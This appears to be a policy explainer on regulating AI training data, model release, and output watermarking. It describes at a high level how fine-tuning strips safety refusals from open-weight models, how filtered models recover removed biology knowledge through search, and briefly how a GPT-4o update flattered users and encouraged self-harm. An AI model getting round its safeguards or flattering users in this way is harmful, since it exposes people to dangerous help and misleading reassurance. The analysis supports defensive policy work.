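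California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to the Californian public or substantially modifies one, whatever the size of the company. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text, which lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary" of the training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic (program-generated) data.

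The summaries published so far give little detail. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary divides its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing would get, at best, a source and a collection period to investigate. The law firm ECJ notes that a developer who bought several datasets through a broker might have to disclose very little.

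xAI sued to block the law. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that rivals could use even a partial list of sources to work out what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

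The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, but legal experts told Transformer, for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad ruling could threaten other transparency laws. Those could include California's SB 53, since most of its duties are also duties to publish. California's best defence is that the summaries its training data law requires are high-level and harmless to business, but this also makes them of little use to authors.

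Nobody outside the company can tell whether a summary is complete, and even courts, which can demand documents, have trouble. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

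### Bias

If a company has rarely hired women, a hiring program trained on its past decisions may learn to reject female applicants. Deleting the column for sex doesn't necessarily help, because hobbies, former schools and gaps in employment can reveal an applicant's sex. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act therefore sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems, including that it should be sufficiently representative.

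A system trained on good data can still be unfair. Curl and Rozenshtein note that bias can also come from the objective a developer sets, and that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A legislator who demands representative data still has to decide what a fair result would be. Once that is settled, a regulator can test for bias without access to the training data, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, though the data may help explain any bias the test finds.

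### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Dangerous abilities are harder to test for safely and much harder to remove after training, so the case for acting on the data beforehand is stronger. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology, training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for the others, first removed documents related to biological weapons and risky virology.

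Their filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics. Any training document containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier, a small program trained to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier added less than 1 percent to the compute needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 percent from a final phase with more specialised text, much of it presumably harmless.

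The researchers measured the loss with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no decline in unrelated abilities.

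Filtering also held up better than other safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo it. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers trained the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still substantially resisted the attack. This is a large improvement, but a serious attacker could do more. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent for that long.

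However, when the filtered models were tested on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, they could usually find the answer if given the relevant abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look up the facts without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing if the user needs help understanding and combining twenty papers. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied information in this way, but supplying the information and also training the models further defeated every defence the researchers tried.

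It is also uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models, because a far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter left in. The questions test only knowledge, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Adding false information about weapons biology as an extra defence didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

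Filtering could be particularly useful under hosted access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the risky material, then let it consult a separate database when answering trusted users, such as vetted researchers. The model would still answer ordinary questions from students or doctors using its general knowledge of biology. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their data, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

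Other proposals would restrict the data at its source, so that safety depends less on how careful each developer is. In February 2026 a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu proposed in *Science* a set of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to the small share that could most help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Since April 2025 US Justice Department rules have barred companies from giving China and several other countries access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, but these rules are meant to stop espionage and protect privacy, not to keep the data out of AI training.

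Access rules are most likely to work for unpublished experimental results. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. In late 2025, a team including James Black and Pannu trained it further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. They could do this because the genomes were public.

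### Testing whether a model has seen a text

An author who doesn't trust a developer's summary can try to get evidence from the model itself. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training set. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its loss on a text is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to each word that came next. The loss is low when the model gave those words high probabilities. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training set.

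Some texts are simply predictable, though, whether or not the model has seen them. A common correction is to subtract the loss of a second "reference" model:

score = loss of the suspect model − loss of the reference model

If the reference model has not seen the text, a strongly negative score suggests that the suspect model has.

Membership inference is sensible in theory but works badly on large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' training data was public, so the researchers knew the right answers. In most settings the methods barely beat random guessing. A model trained on an enormous dataset for only one or a few passes retains little trace of most individual texts. Texts inside and outside the training set can also be hard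 to tell apart, because a news report that was not in the set may share most of its wording with one that was.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes many earlier successes in membership inference to flawed comparisons. For example, if all the texts that weren't in the training data were written after the model was trained, a test can do well just by detecting recent names and events. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark, controls for such confounders. It uses the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data.

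A more powerful method trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method up to models with a billion parameters. It beat guessing, but in realistic settings it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An author can't train dozens of copies of a frontier model to check one book.

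Pooling evidence from many texts is more promising. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from individual paragraphs to judge whether whole documents and collections were in the training data, and they report the first successful membership test on pretrained language models. If a test is right for 52 percent of paragraphs and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 paragraphs would be right about 65 percent of the time, and a vote over 10,000 would almost always be right. In practice the improvement is smaller, because paragraphs by one author have a lot in common and the errors are therefore not independent. Pooling works better for a newspaper with a large archive than for a poet with one short book.

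Training on a particular text is much easier to detect when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small dataset, such as a company's emails, than when the text appears once in the pretraining data. Authors can also make detection easier by hiding a randomly generated sentence many times in their work and later checking whether a model assigns it a higher probability than similar sentences they never used. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues have shown that such "copyright traps" can work if the sentences are long and appear often enough. But developers routinely remove repeated text from training data, and might remove the traps with it.

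Loss-based tests also need the model's probabilities, which hosted services often withhold. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an alternative by Hallinan and colleagues. They give the model the opening of a text, collect several continuations and count how many phrases match the original. A close match is persuasive when the passage is long and unusual, but a poor match proves little, because models learn from many texts they can't reproduce. For a single book, the developer's download records are probably far better evidence than any of these tests, though an author usually has to sue to see them.

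### Proof of training data

A developer that wants to show what it trained on could provide much stronger evidence. The memory test that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed for training transcripts is one part of a longer procedure for this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the item.
2. The developer combines the hashes, plus a small number of its own choice, into a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
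3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
4. The developer gives the inspector a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
5. The inspector recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match it.
6. The inspector takes a small sample of the data and checks that the model remembers each item best just after the point where it supposedly saw it.
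7. The inspector repeats training between a few pairs of checkpoints, chosen at random or because something looks odd, and compares the resulting weights.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false dataset afterwards. Changing one letter in one document would change the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, so they would no longer match the checkpoints.

To check what the model remembers, the inspector compares its loss on a training item d with its average loss on similar texts that the developer kept out of training:

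memorisation of d = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

In the experiments, this number jumped at the checkpoint just after the model trained on d, then slowly fell. A developer that invents checkpoints or splices two training runs together disrupts this pattern. Checking 1 percent of the data this way would take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any training the inspector repeats. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, so the method still needs to be tested at frontier scale.

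The developer has to reveal almost everything a competitor would want, including its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first and supply the full files later, on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The inspector also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which could be difficult if the developer uses chips it designed itself.

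The procedure catches large lies but often misses small ones. The memory test can't detect training data that a developer leaves out of the transcript, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Repeating part of the training did reveal such additions in experiments, the smallest of which was 5 percent of the data between two checkpoints. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or less than one part in 100 million of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Even the 500,000 or so books in the Anthropic settlement would be only about 0.4 percent of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

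Dangerous data may be just as easy to hide, since a few hundred million tokens of specialised biology papers would be about 0.002 percent of the same dataset. The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because that data doesn't exist until the model starts producing answers. This gap was modest in 2023, but developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### Copying, offshore collection and synthetic data

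Anyone can copy public data, so regulators have more control over data that developers have to buy. According to one market analysis that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, two companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, supply expert-labelled data to the roughly twelve frontier laboratories that drive demand for it. A regulator could supervise two companies fairly easily but would have much more trouble supervising everyone who scrapes the web. A definition of "data supplier" broad enough to include scrapers might also catch Wikipedia and individual bloggers.

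Developers can also collect data abroad. Japan's copyright law, for example, permits much copying for machine learning. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. It dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

California and the EU avoid this problem by tying their disclosure duties to where a developer offers its model rather than where it collected the data. A foreign company that wants European customers has to publish a summary of its training data, no matter where it scraped that data. This gives regulators someone to fine, though they still can't easily inspect data on servers in another country.

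Synthetic data makes the origin of a model's knowledge harder to trace. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated books, uses it to write millions of explanations and stories, and trains a second model only on those. The second model may have learned a lot from the books, but its training set doesn't contain them. A membership test on the second model would probably not detect the books, and a proof of training data would correctly confirm that the dataset was synthetic. The inspector would need a separate proof for the first model. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. In the EU's template, the developer names that model if it is on the market, so an author would at least know which model to investigate next.

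Synthetic data is less of a problem for rules about dangerous knowledge. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* examines a document's content, so it can catch a passage about enhancing a virus whether a scientist or a model wrote it.

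## Releasing models: hosted access and downloadable weights

Rules about training data, including filtering, apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Once training ends, the developer can test the model and decide who can use it. Usually nobody else has a copy yet, so a regulator that wants to stop a dangerous model can examine the finished product and deal with a known company. How much control remains after release depends mostly on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

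| After release, can the developer... | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a particular user? | Yes, by closing the account | No |
| See what people use the model for? | Yes, if it keeps logs | Only what users choose to reveal |
| Repair a faulty safeguard? | Yes, for everyone at once | Only for people who install the new version |
| Withdraw the model? | Yes | It can take down its own copy but not anyone else's |
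| Let outsiders study the model's inner workings? | Only those it gives access to | Yes, anyone can |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one hosted and one downloadable. In April 2025, an update to the hosted model, GPT-4o, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but it couldn't have replaced the copies people already had.

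A developer that publishes a model's weights too early can't correct the mistake, because it can't take them back. If it offers only hosted access, it can still publish the weights later, though waiting too long loses it time and customers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

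Hosting a model doesn't give its developer complete control over how it is used or copied. Users find wordings that get past the model's refusals, and competitors can distil it by training their own models on its answers. A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let AI companies share information about such attacks when they come from abroad.

### Why safeguards come off

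A hosted model usually has two kinds of protection. Separate programs screen requests and answers, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. Someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without the screening programs. The copy retains the trained refusals, but further training can remove them.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with limited success. According to Casper and colleagues, designers of such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other teams attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps. Models trained on filtered data withstand hostile training for longer. But Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal take more work.

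Tse and colleagues point out that once one skilled team has stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, people with no technical skill can download it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

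Testing an open-weight model only in the form its developer releases can therefore be badly misleading. A better test measures what the model can do after a capable attacker has modified it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before release, and Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported doing so.

It is unclear who should answer for a modified model. Williams and colleagues expect that the law will have to make original developers plan for modifications, for instance by limiting which ones users can make. That is much harder when the model is a file anyone can edit. The alternative is to regulate the people who modify models, but there are many of them and some are hobbyists. The EU's AI Act addresses only part of the problem, because a modifier takes on a developer's duties only if the changes are significant. Gomes (2026), in *The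 Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that removing a safeguard takes so little computing that it falls far below any threshold for a significant change. A narrower rule in a British bill of 2025 depends on what the model is for, regardless of how much computing was used. It is an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

### Restricted and staged release

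In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the American policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing such risks.

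That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months, and Anthropic could relax it in steps because it had kept control of the weights.

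Developers of open-weight models can do something similar before they publish the weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks, where the same abilities can help both attackers and defenders. The company says that vetted security partners tested the model first, that it then offered broader hosted access, and that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

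Staging a release mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so if a leading developer withholds its weights, the public may still get a comparable model within a year. That delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because software companies can use the time to repair their products, while vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to put in place.

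Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, because its risk is acceptable even with its safeguards removed. They should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and they should not release a red-zone model until they have reduced its risk. Tse and colleagues accept less risk from open-weight models than from hosted ones, because developers can't add protection once the weights are public.

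They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, arguing that a model adds little risk if its abilities are already easy to get. This holds if other downloadable models already have those abilities. But if only hosted models have them, publishing the weights can still add a lot of risk, because hosted models are protected by logging and refusals. The frontier also keeps moving, so a model that could help with a biological weapon can end up well below it without becoming any safer.

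Some researchers are looking for options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer could give users most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers, though Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares users' inputs for it, but current tools can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b. Other researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules that the developer can leave out of the published version, so far only at small scale.

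### Bills that would let the government block a release

In all these examples, the developer decided for itself when a model was safe enough to release. Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would give the government a say in that decision. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

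| Proposal | Who would test the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Set safety standards, block a release and order an emergency halt |
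| FRONTIER Act (revised version, Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |

A pre-release check matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A regulator that approves a hosted model by mistake can order the company to switch it off, but that order comes too late once a model's weights have been published. The same problem affects a House bill from July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

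The SAFE AI Act is unusual in covering internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model before it has any customers. That would let evaluators see a model before the company decides how to release it. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately.

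Testing also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, warns that a pre-release check is binding only to the extent that the government's testing centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed regulator would have to delay harmless models or approve some it hasn't properly examined. The institute adds that because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

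A release law can also make things worse, depending on its details. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that an earlier Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a provision overriding state AI laws. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

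A bill could also set different rules for different kinds of release. A draft statute by Ball defines four "distribution modes": publishing the weights alone, publishing the weights with the code and training data, hosting the model, and putting it on users' devices. With definitions like these, Congress could require developers to get approval before publishing weights but only to file a report when hosting a model.

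### Chinese models in American companies

Congress can stop American companies from publishing models, but not Chinese companies. That limits what any of these bills could achieve, because Chinese laboratories are "now the global default for open-weight AI," according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026).

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Start-ups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.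 They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

Their ban would put the duty on the company using the model, which would be subject to American law. It would be fairly easy to enforce against a contractor that downloads a Chinese model itself. But a contractor that buys software from someone else may not know which model it contains, particularly if the supplier has retrained and renamed the model.

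The purpose of the ban also matters. A model running on a company's own servers doesn't need to send anything to China, so spying through ordinary use is less of a worry than with a hosted Chinese service. A developer could still have trained the model to misbehave in particular circumstances. Casper and colleagues note that such hidden behaviour is a greater danger when many parties have modified a model, which would be true of American open-weight models too.

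The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights. If the problem is that American customers have no good domestic model to download, helping American developers publish could do more than a ban. Helping them would also lead to more releases that cannot be reversed, making it more important to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

### The open-weight paradox

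Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce the safety it is meant to protect. The argument has three steps, and the evidence for each is different.

The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. Gomes expects controls on the distribution of model weights to fail in the same way, since weights are also files. Governments have had reasonable success in controlling exports of physical equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because inspectors can trace it.

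This argument is right about published weights but much less convincing about unpublished ones. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, whereas a frontier model takes months of training on thousands of chips. Until the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, very few people have a copy, and a government can order those people not to release it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

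**Restricting access to models moves their use to places that are harder to see.** Gomes expects people who can't get a model openly to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. The evidence includes chip smuggling, such as a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. It also includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

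Both examples involve products that are already available, which withheld weights are not. A chip buyer can find a smuggler because many thousands of the chips are in circulation, and an employee can open a banned chatbot because it's on the public internet. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, no one can pass them around unless someone steals them. The House chairs' report is probably better evidence for Gomes, since it shows that customers who want downloadable weights will take them from Chinese developers. But those customers want a good, cheap model for ordinary business, whereas someone who wants a particular dangerous ability gains nothing by switching to a model that lacks it.

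Gomes also points out that safeguards on hosted models can fail, because some hosts let customers fine-tune the models. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. But a host can inspect the training examples, reject them and close the account, which nobody can do for a model on a private machine.

Control belongs at the hardware level because chips are physical and few companies make them. Gomes would start with three rules for new chips: signed records of training runs above a set size, regular check-ins with a licensing authority, and a requirement that the most capable models run only on approved machines. The chips would enforce these rules themselves, so people could keep sharing weights.

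This step depends on whether running a strong model takes a large data centre. Serving millions of customers does, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now limits serious misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. But the computing needed can still be fairly small. Smaller models run on a laptop, and a single server with eight H200 chips can hold a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at eight bits per parameter, that model fills one terabyte, and the chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them. The server has about 1 percent of the computing power at which the November 2026 export rule treats a data centre as significant.

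Removing safeguards also takes little computing, as Gomes stresses when arguing against the EU's thresholds. The signed records would therefore miss it unless the rule covered more small jobs than regulators could handle. Hardware rules could catch someone running thousands of copies of a model for fraud or propaganda, but not someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen.

Requiring approved machines would do more, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If a frontier model runs only on machines approved by an authority, people can't use the weights freely, which is most of what openness means. Gomes would in effect also restrict the most dangerous models, but through chips instead of through developers. The chips also don't exist yet in the form the plan needs, and millions of older ones will keep working for years without these controls.

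Gomes concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks from models with extreme capabilities, and that no single kind of control is enough. Given these concessions, the paper is a good argument against restricting ordinary models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer AI chips, so for much of the world a downloaded model may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad.

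The case for withholding a few models still holds, even if openness is usually harmless, because some abilities could do enormous damage and publication is permanent. Unless other developers also hold back, however, the delay lasts only until one of them catches up. Z.AI's staged release is modest evidence that a Chinese developer will accept some delay, although the company eventually published the weights.

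### Model-hosting sites as gatekeepers

After a model is published, only the companies that store and distribute its files still have some control. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope also distribute them. The companies running these sites can see which models are popular, remove files and close uploaders' accounts, so they seem to meet most of Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper.

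Removing models from one hosting site does not reliably prevent access to them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Many users had been making sexual images with them. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban had made the models harder to find by chance, but people who wanted them could still get them.

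Finding the files is difficult too. Casper and colleagues say Hugging Face struggles to reliably identify and remove models that break its rules. An uploader can give a model an innocent name, and testing thousands of models for hidden abilities is expensive. People who modify and re-upload a model also don't reliably keep the original licence's restrictions on its use.

With newer techniques, researchers can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one descends from the other, even without a label. A site could use this to find renamed re-uploads of a model it has removed, and a government contractor could use it to check whether a supplier's model is Chinese in origin, provided the supplier hands over the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that someone who makes the effort can defeat these methods.

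Sites could also check who is downloading. Tse and colleagues see know-your-customer checks at distribution platforms as one of the main controls left after publication. A site could require them only for the few most capable models, so most users would not be checked. The checks would probably deter casual misuse and give investigators a record. But they would protect only the site's own copy, because anyone who passes the check can upload the file elsewhere.

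## How AI output is marked and detected

Taking a model off a hosting site doesn't affect the text and pictures people have already made with it. Some rules therefore apply to the output, and they only work if someone can tell AI output from everything else. One way is a watermark, a signal built into the output that a matching detector can find. Another is provenance metadata, a signed record of how a file was made and edited that is attached to the file. A provider can also log everything its model produces and search the log for a match. If none of these is available, an AI-content detector can guess from the content alone whether AI produced it.

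| Technique | Who has to cooperate | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Whoever runs the model, and whoever holds the key | A tool using that key probably wrote or reworked the content | Little, since the content may be too short, heavily edited or from another model |
| Provenance metadata | The toolmaker, and everyone who later handles the file | A known signer made a particular statement about this exact file | Almost nothing, since a screenshot removes the record |
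| Output log | The provider | The provider's model produced something very similar | Only that this provider has no close match on record |
| AI-content detector | Nobody | The content resembles AI output | The content resembles human work |

A watermark, a signed record or a log entry links content to a particular provider, but only if that provider took part. A detector can be run on any content, but a positive result doesn't identify the source.

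### The green list

The easiest text watermark to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermark adds some steps before the draw:

1. A program combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
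2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, is often one half.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model converts the new scores to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The lists depend on the previous token, so a word that is green in one place may be red in the next. With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before the bonus, the model picks green 88 percent of the time. But a red token that had a 99 percent chance before the bonus still has at least about a 93 percent chance after it. "Barack" is still followed by "Obama", and the watermark leaves almost no trace there.

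To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists for each token and counts the green ones. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will land on green about γ of the time, so the detector calculates how far the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and z is in standard deviations. With γ = 0.5 and 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, a score that an unmarked text would reach by chance roughly once in 100,000 times. With 16 green tokens out of 25, z is only 1.4. An unmarked text would score that high about one time in ten, so the score isn't enough to show that the text is marked.

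Both texts are about 65 percent green, and the only real difference is their length. For a given green share, z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so at 65 percent a text needs about 180 tokens to reach z = 4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They generated 200-token continuations of news articles with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and detected 98.4 percent of them. On average, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green. The missed passages were mostly predictable text, often human writing that the model had memorised.

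The calculation assumes that each token is independently green or not, but real text repeats phrases. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment. Counting each repeated phrase only once corrects for this.

### Keeping the model's odds

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which slightly but measurably lowers output quality. Later schemes keep the probabilities the same and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI.

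Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words generate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The program picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the values of r^(1/p) are about 0.32 and 0.57, so the program picks "grey". Over many contexts with these same probabilities, it still picks "overcast" 60 percent of the time.

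The detector recomputes r for each word in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). The total averages 1 per word in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the chosen words tend to have high values of r. In marked text, the average is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely options and stays at 1 where it had only one, so predictable text is no easier to mark this way.

One drawback is that the same prompt with the same key always produces the same answer. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir solved this in 2023. In their scheme, the model first writes with ordinary randomness until the text contains enough unpredictable choices, which then help to seed the watermark, so each answer has its own seed. Without the key, no practical test can distinguish marked text from unmarked text, even after many queries. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*,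 call this scheme the strongest version of the idea. However, very short answers carry no mark.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each word by tournament. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score for every round, and the higher score wins each match. The final winner goes into the text. With two candidates per match, the model's average odds don't change, because the key is as likely to favour one as the other. A stronger setting gives a clearer signal but distorts the odds. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. SynthID-Text also stops marking when a run of words repeats, so that the key doesn't repeatedly bias the text in the same way.

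Google tested whether the mark affected quality by giving marked answers to some Gemini users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. That is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark, though Google ran the test itself and ratings could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

Nemecek and colleagues ran their own tests of the watermark on two open-weight models, using Google's published code. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On programming tasks, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector caught 39 percent of 200-token passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than chance.

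### Text watermarks in use

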